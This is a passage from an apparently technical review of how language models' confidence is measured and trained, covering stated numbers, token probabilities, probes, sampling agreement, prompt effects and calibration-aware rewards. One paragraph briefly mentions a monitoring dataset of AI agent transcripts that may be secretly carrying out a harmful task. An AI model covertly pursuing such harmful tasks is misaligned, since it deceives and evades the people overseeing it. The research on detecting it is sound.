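They asked for confidence in three formats. One was a whole number from 0 to 100. Another was a choice of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea". The last was a decision to answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and none for a pass. If all the formats measured the same underlying confidence, they should rank the questions in a similar order. The researchers required a rank correlation of at least 0.60 for each pair:

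| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.13 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | 0.25 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.07 |

The correlations are low partly because 13,121 of the 15,000 numbers were 90 or higher, so there was little variation to rank. But the models' replies also contradict each other. An answer with probability p of being right earns p − 2(1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above two thirds. A model that is 90% confident should therefore answer, yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had stated 90 or more. A result about "stated confidence" may apply only to the format in which the model was asked for it.

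The researchers had predicted that sampling agreement would be the best calibrated signal, followed by the probe and then stated confidence. On the test data as a whole, the ECEs were 0.043, 0.037 and 0.036, too close to tell apart, so the prediction failed. These figures also came from different sets of questions. On the 842 questions that had all three signals, stated confidence had the lowest ECE but, as noted earlier, a worse Brier score than sampling agreement. Adding the probe gives the full comparison:

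| Signal | ECE | Reliability error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated label, recalibrated | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Compared with stated confidence, sampling agreement has worse reliability, which raises its Brier score by 0.006, but better resolution, which lowers it by 0.032. The probe comes close to sampling agreement, although Ghosh and colleagues trained it to predict whether the model's ten answers would disagree more than usual, rather than whether an answer would be correct. It is therefore partly a forecast of the signal in the last row, made with one pass over the question instead of ten complete answers.

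A probe can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with the model's knowledge. For example, it might learn to recognise words that are typical of questions about obscure people. To check this, the researchers trained a simple classifier only on weighted word counts from the question (TF-IDF) and compared it with the probe at the earliest layer where the probe became useful. The probe did no better than the classifier in 12 of 24 combinations of model and question set, including nine of the 11 on factual recall.

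For the 1.5-billion-parameter model on questions about popular subjects, the probe had an AUROC of 0.864 at that early layer and 0.941 at its best layer, compared with 0.882 for the word counts. The probes beat the word counts at their best layers in all 24 combinations, but only combinations where they did so were included. The later layers probably contain extra information, but much of the signal can be recovered from the text of the question alone.

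The audit covers one family of fairly small models, and only 10 of the 30 combinations contributed to the 842 matched questions. Its ranking of the three signals may not hold for larger models.

### Missing replies in African languages

Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, compared stated numbers with real token probabilities on 500 multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages. The seven open-weight models answered each question several times with the options in a different order. One prompt asked only for a letter, and Grimbly divided each letter's probability by the total for all the letters. A separate prompt asked for a letter and a percentage. These are the results where both prompts gave a usable reply:

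| Score | ECE, English | AUROC, English | ECE, African languages | AUROC, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.231 | 0.68 | 0.561 | 0.55 |
| Token probability | 0.231 | 0.83 | 0.429 | 0.60 |

In English, stated numbers and token probabilities have the same ECE, but token probabilities separate right from wrong answers far better. In the African languages, token probabilities are better on both measures. Grimbly doesn't find the advantage for stated numbers that Tian and colleagues reported. This could be because Tian and colleagues used mostly commercial models, short written answers and sampled probabilities.

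Counting only usable replies affects the comparison because the percentage prompt failed more often on harder questions. In the African languages, nearly every reply to the letter-only prompt was usable, compared with 91% of replies to the percentage prompt (84% in Wolof). On questions where the percentage prompt failed, the letter-only prompt was right about 30% of the time, compared with 36% on the other questions. In English, the figures were 48% and 71%.

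Leaving out unusable replies changes which prompt appears more accurate. On African-language questions where both replies were usable, the percentage prompt was right 36.5% of the time and the letter-only prompt 35.7%. Counting unusable replies as wrong gives 33.4% for the percentage prompt and 35.4% for the letter-only prompt.

Grimbly also counted each failed reply as a wrong answer given with the model's average confidence. This raised the ECE of stated numbers by 0.029 on average in the African languages and by 0.051 in English, but Grimbly didn't repeat the matched comparison this way. If it had, token probabilities would probably still do better in the African languages, and they might also do better in English, where the two methods tied.

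The prompts produced the same answer on only 73% of the African-language questions, so each ECE describes a somewhat different set of answers. This doesn't explain most of the 0.132 gap, which was still 0.105 on questions where the answers matched. But on a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the gap was only 0.009 overall, and stated numbers had a slightly lower ECE where the answers matched.

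Recalibration with Platt scaling, fitted separately for each model and language, reduced the ECE in the African languages from 0.43 to about 0.05 for token probabilities and to 0.04 for stated numbers. But the AUROC of the stated numbers stayed close to chance.

Grimbly calculated what share of questions models could answer in an African language if their error rate had to be no higher than in English. Using token probabilities to choose which questions to answer, the models could answer only 7.6%, and recalibration didn't raise this share. Low accuracy is part of the reason, but a perfect ranking of the same answers would raise the share to 50.8%.

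### Giving every method the labels

A trained head has an advantage over a raw stated number or token probability because it is trained on labels showing which past answers were right. From these labels it can learn, for example, that the model is right only 40% of the time on a certain kind of question. A raw stated number can't reflect those labels, and it may have a poor Brier score for that reason alone. A fair comparison is between the head and a stated number or token probability recalibrated on the same labels.

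Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, report such a comparison as part of a study on combining human and AI judgements. The task is to predict whether an answer from Qwen3.5-9B is correct, so that a system can choose between the model's answer and a person's. The researchers scored four signals from the model's outputs and two probes on its hidden states, before and after Platt scaling:

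| Signal | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.221 | 0.020 | 0.235 | 0.198 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.130 | 0.037 | 0.222 | 0.197 |
| Entropy of the sampled answers | 0.629 | 0.025 | 0.663 | 0.189 |
| "Computed confidence", another output score | 0.250 | 0.016 | 0.255 | 0.187 |
| Linear probe | 0.141 | 0.072 | 0.198 | 0.184 |
| Small neural network as probe | 0.125 | 0.039 | 0.202 | 0.196 |

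Before scaling, the linear probe's Brier score is 0.037 better than the stated number's. After scaling, the difference is 0.014, so more than half of the probe's advantage came from calibration that anyone with the labels could have added. The stated number has the better ECE (0.020 against 0.072). The raw figures for entropy mean little because entropy measures how much the samples disagree, not the probability of being right, though a fitted curve can convert it into a probability.

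The low ECEs after scaling also overstate how well calibrated the scores are. Shi and colleagues warn that an ECE computed on several datasets together mostly measures how well the curve fits the mixture. Suppose a recalibrated score is 70% for every answer in two datasets of equal size, and the model is right on 50% of one and 90% of the other. The combined ECE is zero, but the score is wrong by 20 points on each dataset. For output signals from three commercial models, scaling lowered the combined ECE to between 0.04 and 0.09, but the ECE within each dataset stayed between 0.14 and 0.18, which is the error a user with only one kind of task would see.

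Better calibration also did little to improve the choice between the human's answer and the model's, which the numbers were meant to support. With answers from Claude Sonnet or Gemini, choosing correctly every time would have raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points. But across 260 combinations of dataset, signal, scaling and type of help for the human, the best rule for choosing was on average 0.3 points worse than always using whichever of the two was more accurate overall.

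Other results fit the earlier point that recalibration can fix calibration but not ranking. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) reports cuts in ECE of 39% to 93% for token-based scores on maths questions. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), the Platt curve fitted to stated confidence sloped upward in all 22 combinations of model and task, so recalibration never changed the order of the answers.

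The objection about labels therefore applies differently to a ranking measure, since Platt scaling would not have improved the ranking given by the stated scores of Mahaut and colleagues. Testing whether hidden states add anything to a ranking requires comparing the probe with another method that can use labels to reorder the cases. The word-count classifier of Ghosh and colleagues is one such method, and *Pinocchio* (2026) uses another, a logistic regression that combines stated confidence with reply length. A probe that beats both methods on new data gives much stronger evidence that the hidden states contain extra information than one that beats only the raw stated number.

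### How useful sampling agreement is

Agreement among repeated answers needs neither labels nor access to the model, but its results vary widely. It had the best Brier score in the audit by Ghosh and colleagues, but the worst AUARC in the tests by Merdjanovska and colleagues after they corrected for ties.

The number and type of samples probably explain part of this. Ghosh and colleagues compared ten answers, including worked solutions to maths problems, where different attempts can go wrong in different ways. Merdjanovska and colleagues sampled a class label only four times, usually without reasoning, so agreement could take only a few values. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.573, which rose to 0.622 when Qwen3-32B reasoned first. Averaging the stated numbers from four runs worked better, with an AUARC of 0.734. The digit-weighted number did about as well (0.736) with a quarter of the compute.

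If a model answers with a single letter and doesn't reason, more samples only give a more precise estimate of its token probabilities. This fits Grimbly's results, where going from 10 to 40 sampled letters raised the AUROC in the African languages by at most 0.024 for any of the three models tested.

Sampling also can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. On an earlier collection of questions, Shi and colleagues compared agreement among five answers with a trained head that reads the question, the model's reasoning and its answer. They trained this head together with small adapters on 348 labelled answers. Over five datasets, the head's average AUROC was 0.728 and that of agreement was 0.698, but the difference could be due to chance.

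The head's advantage over agreement was clearer on transcripts of AI agents that might be secretly carrying out a harmful task. The model gave the same verdict all five times on 62% of these transcripts, and agreement had an AUROC of 0.560, compared with 0.665 for the head. Both methods missed a lot of what could be predicted. Across the five datasets, knowing whether the model's other four answers to a question were right predicted whether the fifth was right with an AUROC of 0.860.

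## What changes when only the prompt, the scale or the context changes

The comparisons so far differ in their models, questions, prompts and scoring rules, so it is hard to tell why their results conflict. A more controlled experiment keeps the question, and sometimes the answer, the same and changes one part of the measurement.

### The same answer in three contexts

In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang tested how much the comparison between stated numbers and token probabilities depends on the text before the answer. They ran five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, for 20 combinations in all. The prompt, taken from Tian and colleagues, asks for a short guess and the probability that it is correct. Kim and Kang kept the answer and stated number from each reply fixed, along with the label marking the answer right or wrong.

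They then placed the same answer in three contexts and took the geometric mean of its token probabilities in each:

| Context | User's message | Model's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | The question, then "Answer:" | The answer |
| "Answer:" slot | The question | "Answer:", then the answer |
| "Guess:" slot | The request for a guess and a probability | "Guess:", then the answer |

The models had originally written their answers in the "Guess:" slot. These are the averages over the 20 combinations:

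| Score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token score, bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token score, "Answer:" slot | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token score, "Guess:" slot | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The token score barely separates right answers from wrong ones after a bare question, but in the "Guess:" slot it separates them better than the stated number does. Its AUROC was higher in that slot than after a bare question in all 20 combinations, so the context changes how the scores rank the answers as well as how large the scores are.

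The average ECE of the token score hardly changes between the two contexts, although it rises sharply in some cases and falls sharply in others. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 in the "Guess:" slot. For a model that gets 70% of the questions right, 0.149 is 55 points too low and 0.732 is only 3 points too high. For a model that gets 30% right, 0.149 is 15 points too low and 0.732 is 43 points too high. Which context gives better calibration therefore depends on how hard the questions are.

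The ECE gap between stated numbers and token scores shifted by 0.287 on average, almost as much as the original gap of 0.304. Which method was better calibrated changed in eight of the 20 combinations. The AUROC gap shifted by 0.189, more than its original size of 0.145. Which method ranked better changed in 13 combinations, and the confidence intervals support the change in eight of them.

The shift was at least as large in four bigger models, including one with 72 billion parameters. It was smaller and less consistent in base models, though many of their replies were not in the requested format and had to be left out.

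### Which part of the prompt matters

The "Guess:" slot has both a longer prompt and a different label before the answer. To separate these effects, Kim and Kang combined four prompts with both labels and measured the AUROC of the token score:

| User's message | Label "Answer:" | Label "Guess:" |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.549 | 0.611 |
| Request for a short guess | 0.722 | 0.719 |
| Confidence prompt without the probability request | 0.742 | 0.759 |
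| Full confidence prompt | 0.709 | 0.757 |

Most of the improvement comes from asking for a short guess. Also asking for a probability doesn't improve the ranking. One likely reason the short guess helps is that chat models tend to answer a bare question with a full sentence, so a one-word answer gets a low probability whether it is right or wrong. The instruction removes this difference in style, and the probabilities then depend more on the content of the answer.

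Another possible explanation is that the "Guess:" slot favours answers that the model wrote there. The models always picked the most likely next token, so their answers score well in the context that produced them. Kim and Kang checked this with new answers that the models wrote when asked only for a short guess. The token scores of these answers had an AUROC of 0.573 after the bare question, 0.775 in the short-guess prompt that produced them and 0.730 in the "Guess:" slot. A suitable instruction therefore helps even when the answer comes from a different prompt.

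The effect remains after recalibration. With a separate calibration curve fitted in each context, the token score's Brier score was 0.196 after the bare question and 0.170 in the "Guess:" slot. With isotonic regression, using a curve from the wrong context raised the Brier score by a further 0.12 to 0.15. The curve therefore needs refitting when the prompt changes, even if the model stays the same.

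Context matters much less in multiple-choice tests where both prompts ask for a single letter. There, the ECE gap shifted by at most 0.057 for four of the five models, but for Qwen3.5-9B it shifted by 0.148 and 0.343 on the two datasets tested. The AUROC gap shifted by 0.043 on average, and the same method always had the higher AUROC.

### Stated confidence in a supplied answer

Stated numbers also depend on details that shouldn't matter. Kim and Kang wrote an answer of their choice after "Guess:" and let the model add only the probability. On trivia questions with several accepted spellings, the models gave the dataset's main spelling 15 percentage points more confidence than an alternative spelling of the same answer. The main spelling is much closer to how the models write their own correct answers.

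A correct answer received only 5.6 points more confidence than a plausible wrong answer that another model had given. The wrong answer got the higher number in 22% of the pairs, and the two tied in 46%. On trivia, when the correct answer was given in an alternative spelling, the wrong answers received slightly more confidence on average. The models still gave low confidence to absurd answers, with the correct answer to an unrelated question getting only 18%.

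When a model had answered a question wrongly, it gave its own wrong answer a probability 4.4 points higher than another model's wrong answer, and about the same as the correct one. The prompt didn't identify the author, so the difference may only reflect what the model treats as true. If someone pastes in a colleague's answer and asks how likely it is to be right, the number will depend partly on how the colleague worded it.

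### What a comparison should report

Kim and Kang turned their results into a checklist for researchers who compare the two methods. The right-hand column gives the evidence for each item:

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The prompt and sampling settings that produced the answer | In the "Guess:" slot, answers written there scored 0.187 higher than answers from another prompt |
| Whether the token score and label refer to the model's own answer | Scoring the reference answer instead moved the ECE gap by up to 0.224 |
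| The full text before the scored answer | Changing it moved the ECE gap by 0.287 |
| How token probabilities are combined | Using only the first token moved the ECE gap by 0.05 to 0.06 |
| The rule for marking answers right, and the answer format | Requiring an exact match moved the ECE gap by 0.181 after a bare question and 0.005 in the "Guess:" slot |
| A ranking measure such as AUROC next to ECE | The ECE result depends on the model's accuracy |
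| How ECE is calculated, including the bins | Other methods moved the gap by up to 0.027 |
| Confidence intervals for the gap | Five of the 13 apparent changes in the better ranking method could be chance |
| The source and exact wording of any supplied answer | Different spellings of a correct answer changed stated confidence by 15 points |

The marking rule has uneven effects because it changes measured accuracy. Exact matching lowered accuracy from 49% to 39% on the three datasets where Kim and Kang compared the rules. This brought accuracy closer to the low token scores after a bare question and further from the high stated numbers. In the "Guess:" slot, both scores were already too high, so both looked worse by about the same amount.

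### Changing the scale

*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) kept the questions the same and changed the range of numbers a model could use to state its confidence. It tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen3 models on general knowledge, school maths and common misconceptions. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each model used between 15 and 28 different numbers, and its three most common made up 78% to 92% of its replies. This is similar to the result for film reviews, where Qwen3-32B used eight values.

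The probabilities the models gave most often were also too high. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 for 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those answers were right. GPT-5.2 wrote 95 most often, and 85% of those answers were right.

Dai and Wang then tried scales from 0 to 5, 10, 20 and 50, adding an older Llama 3 model for this comparison. They converted every reply to a number between 0 and 1, so 15 out of 20 became 0.75. They judged each scale mainly by meta-d′ ("meta-d-prime"), a measure from psychology of how well someone's confidence separates their own right answers from their wrong ones. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) calls telling right answers from wrong ones in this way a Type-2 question, and answering the original question Type 1.

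To calculate meta-d′, Dai and Wang count every number above a threshold as high confidence. If H is the share of right answers with high confidence and F is the share of wrong answers with high confidence, then

meta-d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If a model is highly confident in 84% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, meta-d′ is therefore about 1. If the two shares are equal, it is 0. A general tendency towards high numbers raises both shares, and comparing them is meant to cancel this out.

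The scale from 0 to 20 did best for all seven models. Average meta-d′ rose from 1.51 on the usual scale to 1.59. For a model that gives high confidence to 20% of its wrong answers, this small gain is equivalent to raising the share of right answers with high confidence from about 75% to 77%. Dai and Wang also divide meta-d′ by d′, a measure of performance on the original task, and this ratio rose from 0.76 to 0.82. The improvement for GPT-5.2 was the same at three temperatures and with two other versions of the prompt.

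The scale from 0 to 20 may not be better, because the threshold falls in a different place on each scale. "Above 0.9" means at least 91 out of 100 or 19 out of 20, but on the scale from 0 to 10 it means 10, so a model that writes 9 out of 10 counts as unconfident. AUROC would avoid this problem, but Dai and Wang report it only for the usual scale.

The ratio is also hard to interpret because Dai and Wang calculate d′ from the same stated confidence, with a different threshold, instead of from a separate measure of task performance. According to *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), meta-d′ is also valid only for tasks with two alternatives, but their questions include four-option tests and maths problems with free-form answers.

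The scale from 0 to 20 also improved calibration, but most of that gain seems to depend on how the bins are drawn. On general knowledge, GPT-5.2's ECE fell from 0.082 to 0.054 with bins of equal width, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 with bins that each hold the same number of answers. Llama 4 Maverick's ECE fell from 0.115 to 0.082 with equal widths, but only from 0.078 to 0.075 with equal numbers. When most replies are 90, 95 or 100, a small change in the edges of the bins can move many of them into a different bin.

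### Shifted and irregular ranges

Dai and Wang also raised the bottom of the scale and told the models that the new lowest number meant no confidence. A range from 20 to 100 made little difference, but with a range from 60 to 100, every model did clearly worse, and GPT-5.2's ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.69. The models didn't spread their replies over the new range. For the smaller Qwen3 model, the middle 90% of replies covered only 3.1% of that range, or about one point.

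In the ferry example, where the scale runs from 60 to 100, the model should write 90 for a 75% chance. If it still uses a scale from 0 to 100 and writes 75, converting that answer back to a probability gives (75 − 60) / 40, or 37.5%.

The models also prefer round numbers on irregular ranges, though less strongly. With ranges such as 0 to 73 and 14 to 86, between 69% and 83% of replies were multiples of five, compared with 89% to 97% on the usual scale. With a range from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of replies fell well outside the permitted range. Changing the top of the scale from 100 to 97 lowered the ratio by 0.02 for every model, which suggests that the models treat 100 as a special value.

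Dai and Wang looked at the token probabilities of two of the open models at the point where the number begins. On the usual scale, multiples of five held 92% and 94% of the probability among the leading candidates. On a scale from 0 to 20, they still held 67% and 70%, although only five of the 21 permitted numbers are multiples of five. The rounding is therefore present before the software picks a number. An expected number calculated from these probabilities can fall between the round values, but it is still an average of mostly round candidates.

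Dai and Wang attribute the rounding to how often numbers appear in training text. Their data fit this explanation, but they didn't test it because they didn't measure those frequencies. The match between token probabilities and written numbers is unsurprising, since the software picks the written numbers from those probabilities.

Rounding doesn't explain the context effect. When Kim and Kang asked for a whole number from 0 to 100 instead of a decimal from 0 to 1, changing the context still shifted the ECE gap by 0.274 and the AUROC gap by 0.210.

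### Rewording the request

Small changes in wording often matter less than changes in the scale. In *Look It Up* (2025), the numbers produced by two versions of a confidence request correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet on 100 questions. But a correlation doesn't show whether one version gives higher numbers overall. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that stated numbers were steadier when the request for an answer was reworded (average robustness score 0.986) than when the request for confidence was reworded (0.913).

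Some rewordings of a prompt stop a model from giving a readable confidence. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), Mistral 7B, given a paraphrased prompt, stated a readable confidence in only 0.2% of its replies about film reviews and 0.6% of those about news topics. A calibration score based on so few replies would be almost meaningless.

### Trained heads under a changed prompt

Kim and Kang did not test trained output layers, and neither did Dai and Wang. A new prompt can still change such a layer's output, even though the layer's weights stay fixed, because it changes the hidden states the layer takes as input.

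In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos fitted probes to predict the correct option in multiple-choice questions, using one standard prompt. They then applied the same probes to hidden states from a minimal prompt containing only the question, the options and "Answer:". The average AUROC fell by 0.111, from about 0.93 to 0.82. The questions and weights were the same, so the change in prompt caused the drop.

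The results for probes fitted on one model and transferred to another, using coordinates both models share, changed by only 0.011. Bakker and Louizos, who ran this test, suggest that a probe fitted and used on the same model may rely on features tied to a particular prompt style, and that these features don't survive a transfer between models. They call this explanation tentative because they tested only a few prompts.

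Changing the style of the question has a similar effect. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) had a language model rewrite medical exam questions as patient questions, clinical notes and casual messages. They trained probes on the textbook style and tested them on new facts in all four styles. The AUROC was 0.095 lower on average in the three other styles. The loss may be larger in practice, because they used each style's test results to pick its best layer, while a real system would have to choose one layer in advance.

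Probes can do worse on altered text even when they are retrained on it. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos to true and false statements, translated them or changed their word order, and trained new probes on each version. The new probes got worse as the text became less like ordinary writing, so the hidden states themselves separated true from false less clearly. On simple factual statements, P(True) got worse faster than the probes did. Stacey and colleagues found that refitted linear probes did well on new datasets, but those datasets contained ordinary text.

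The instruction also affects what a new probe learns. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) compared statements on their own with the same statements preceded by a request to judge whether they were correct. The request changed the direction the probes learned and could help them generalise to other factual tasks. Researchers who report a probe's score therefore need to give the full prompt, as with token probabilities.

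### Which disagreements these effects can explain

Conflicting findings about token probabilities could be partly due to the context in which they were measured. Kim and Kang reviewed 12 earlier studies and found that this context varied. Ni and colleagues (2024) found that token probabilities worked better than stated confidence on less common questions, but their prompt also asked the model whether it was certain. That resembles the context in which token scores did best for Kim and Kang. If the prompt had contained only the question, stated confidence might have worked better.

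The effect applies less directly to Tian and colleagues' result in favour of stated numbers, because they estimated probabilities from ten sampled answers and had no token score to read in another context. A different prompt could still have changed which answers the models gave, but Kim and Kang didn't test agreement among sampled answers.

Context probably doesn't explain Grimbly's English results either. Token probabilities had an AUROC 0.15 higher than stated numbers, while context shifted the gap by only 0.043 on average in Kim and Kang's multiple-choice tests. In the African languages the gap was 0.05, so context could account for much of it.

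Rounding helps explain why stated numbers often rank answers poorly and why Ghosh and colleagues found little agreement between three ways of stating confidence. It can't explain why the models they tested declined to answer questions on which those models had stated at least 90% confidence.

The trained probes' lead in Mahaut and colleagues' study also needs a different explanation, such as the probes' training on labelled statements. Kim and Kang's results show only that the methods without labels might have scored differently with other prompts. Bakker and Louizos's results suggest that the probes' lead could shrink if the prompt changed after training.

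## What training does to each kind of number

Training changes the model itself, whereas the experiments so far mostly changed how researchers got a probability from it. Training can improve a model's probabilities on familiar questions while making them worse on others. In 2022, Lin and colleagues ran the first experiment comparing stated numbers and token probabilities after training, using GPT-3 and simple arithmetic.

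### GPT-3 on arithmetic

GPT-3's answers stayed fixed, so training could change only the confidence attached to them. For stated numbers, Lin and colleagues divided the questions into narrow types by operation and number of digits, and measured how often GPT-3 was right on 100 questions of each type. They then trained it to write that success rate after every answer of the type. For token probabilities, they trained it to write "True" or "False" after each answer, depending on whether that particular answer was right. They also evaluated the probability GPT-3 gave to the answer's own tokens as a measure of confidence, which needs no training.

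All the training questions involved addition or subtraction. One test set covered multiplication and division. The other had questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. These are the Brier scores, where lower is better:

| Score | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number, trained | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Probability of "True", trained | 0.337 | 0.117 |
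| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Same number every time | 0.341 | 0.153 |

Neither method is better on both sets because each set exposes a different weakness. GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the training questions but 65% on the questions with several right answers. On those questions, both token scores were far too low, and the stated numbers were too low by a smaller amount. The answer "7" can have a low token probability because "11" and "13" are also good answers. The probability of "True" avoids that problem, but GPT-3 had learned it mostly from wrong answers. Lin and colleagues suspect that it overfitted because they had no good way to stop its training early.

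Multiplication and division questions have one right answer each, and their difficulty was close to that of the training questions. The weak point here is the label for the stated numbers, a success rate for a whole type of question, which doesn't distinguish between answers of the same type. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low label because GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong. Token probabilities can differ within a type, which probably explains why they did better while the stated numbers only matched a constant.

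The comparison therefore mixes the effects of how the model gives its number and which label it was trained on. Lin and colleagues also found that 50 examples in the prompt calibrated stated numbers almost as well as fine-tuning on 10,000. Apparently, GPT-3 could already estimate how likely it was to be right, and fine-tuning mostly taught it how to report that estimate.

### What ordinary post-training does

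Developers usually train models for purposes other than improving their probabilities, which change as a side effect. In the best-known example, OpenAI reported in 2023 that the pretrained GPT-4 model's token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training made their calibration much worse. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites that report as evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning erodes calibration. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely.

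Newer results are mostly consistent with this. Nakkiran and colleagues found that only pretrained models answering without reasoning were reliably calibrated. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) attributes overconfidence after training on human preferences to "preference collapse", in which a model comes to favour the preferred option too strongly.

The earlier example of the biased coin shows why a reward for correctness has this effect. Suppose "Yes" is right on 70% of the questions that look alike to the model. Pretraining favours a probability of 0.7 for "Yes". If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that answers "Yes" with probability s earns on average

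0.7s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.3 + 0.4s

This is highest at s = 1, so the reward pushes the token probability towards certainty. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that the best policy puts all its probability on a single chain of reasoning. This claim is too strong, because any mixture of chains that all end in the right answer earns the same reward.

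Their measurements are also more mixed than their account of "calibration degeneration" suggests. They trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with a correctness reward, and accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 49.0% to 60.4%. The ECE of the token probabilities improved from 0.311 to 0.248, but their AUROC worsened from 0.796 to 0.749. The paper's main evidence of harm is a rise from 0.312 to 0.362 in a version of ECE that counts only overconfident bins. By definition, this version can't exceed the full ECE from the same bins, so 0.362 and 0.248 can't both describe the same data.

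Stated numbers follow a similar pattern, even though nobody trained them in these runs. The table adds results from Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Each cell gives the value before and after training with a correctness reward:

| Experiment | Accuracy, same task | ECE, same task | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
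| Damani and colleagues, questions on several articles | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.40 → 0.46 |
| Damani and colleagues, maths | 56.1% → 72.9% | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.45 → 0.49 |
| Ma and colleagues, maths | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.44 → 0.37 | not tested |
| Wang and colleagues, maths | 59.3% → 64.2% | 0.34 → 0.32 | 0.47 → 0.52 |

On the trained task, the ECE improves because accuracy rises toward the model's confidence, which was already too high. On other tasks, accuracy hardly rises or even falls, and the ECE gets worse.

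The first row is an extreme case. The trained model's published accuracy was 63.0%, its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, and its AUROC was 0.50. A model with that accuracy would get exactly these scores if it always stated 100%. On the other tasks, the trained model's accuracy was 53.9% and its ECE and Brier score were both 0.46, which also fits a model that always states 100%.

### A Brier term in the reward

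Damani and colleagues proposed a small change to the reward, which they call RLCR. The model reasons, answers, discusses its uncertainty and states a probability q. With y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

reward = y − (q − y)²

A natural worry is that the model could do well by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0%. To see why it can't, let p be the chance that a given answer is right. The expected reward is

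p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)²

As with any proper scoring rule, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is right. That maximum is p², which grows with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets a reward of zero.

Logarithmic loss fails this test, although it is also proper. An answer given with an honest 50% confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, would earn 0. The wrong answer would also earn more than any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. If the reward were for calibration alone, it would earn more than every uncertain answer.

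The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two articles. The researchers removed one or both articles from two thirds of the questions, so that the model often lacked what it needed. They compared the RLCR model with several scores for answers from an ordinarily trained one, on HotpotQA and on six other datasets:

| Score | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
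|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number, correctness reward | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Stated number, RLCR | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Linear probe on the last layer | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Second model trained to judge answers | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |

RLCR reduced accuracy on HotpotQA only slightly (62.1% compared with 63.0%). Its advantage is clearest on the other tasks, although an ECE of 0.21 is still large. The token probabilities ranked HotpotQA answers best, and they were the only score in the lower four rows that wasn't trained on labels. Recalibration could have removed much of their 0.36 error on that dataset, but the paper doesn't test this.

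The reward accounts for most of the gain. Without its discussion of uncertainty, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. Adding such a discussion to the ordinary model lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The results were less clear on maths. RLCR and the second model tied on ECE at 0.10, but the second model ranked answers better (AUROC 0.78 compared with 0.67). Briefly training the model to imitate 500 discussions of uncertainty by DeepSeek-R1, before applying RLCR, raised RLCR's AUROC to 0.78, but accuracy on other tasks fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

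### Separate credit for reasoning and confidence

RLCR gives one reward to a whole reply, which can reinforce a bad number. Suppose one reply solves a problem but states 20% confidence, and another fails and states 10%. Their rewards are 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 and 0 − 0.01 = −0.01. Training compares replies to the same question, so it makes every token of the first reply more likely, including the "20%". It also makes every token of the second less likely, including the sensible "10%".

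The method of Ma and colleagues, called DCPO, has the model write its reasoning and answer in one block and its confidence in another. Correctness determines the credit for the first block only. The confidence block gets its own reward:

confidence reward = −|q − target|
target = λ × (share of the group's replies that are right) + (1 − λ) × y

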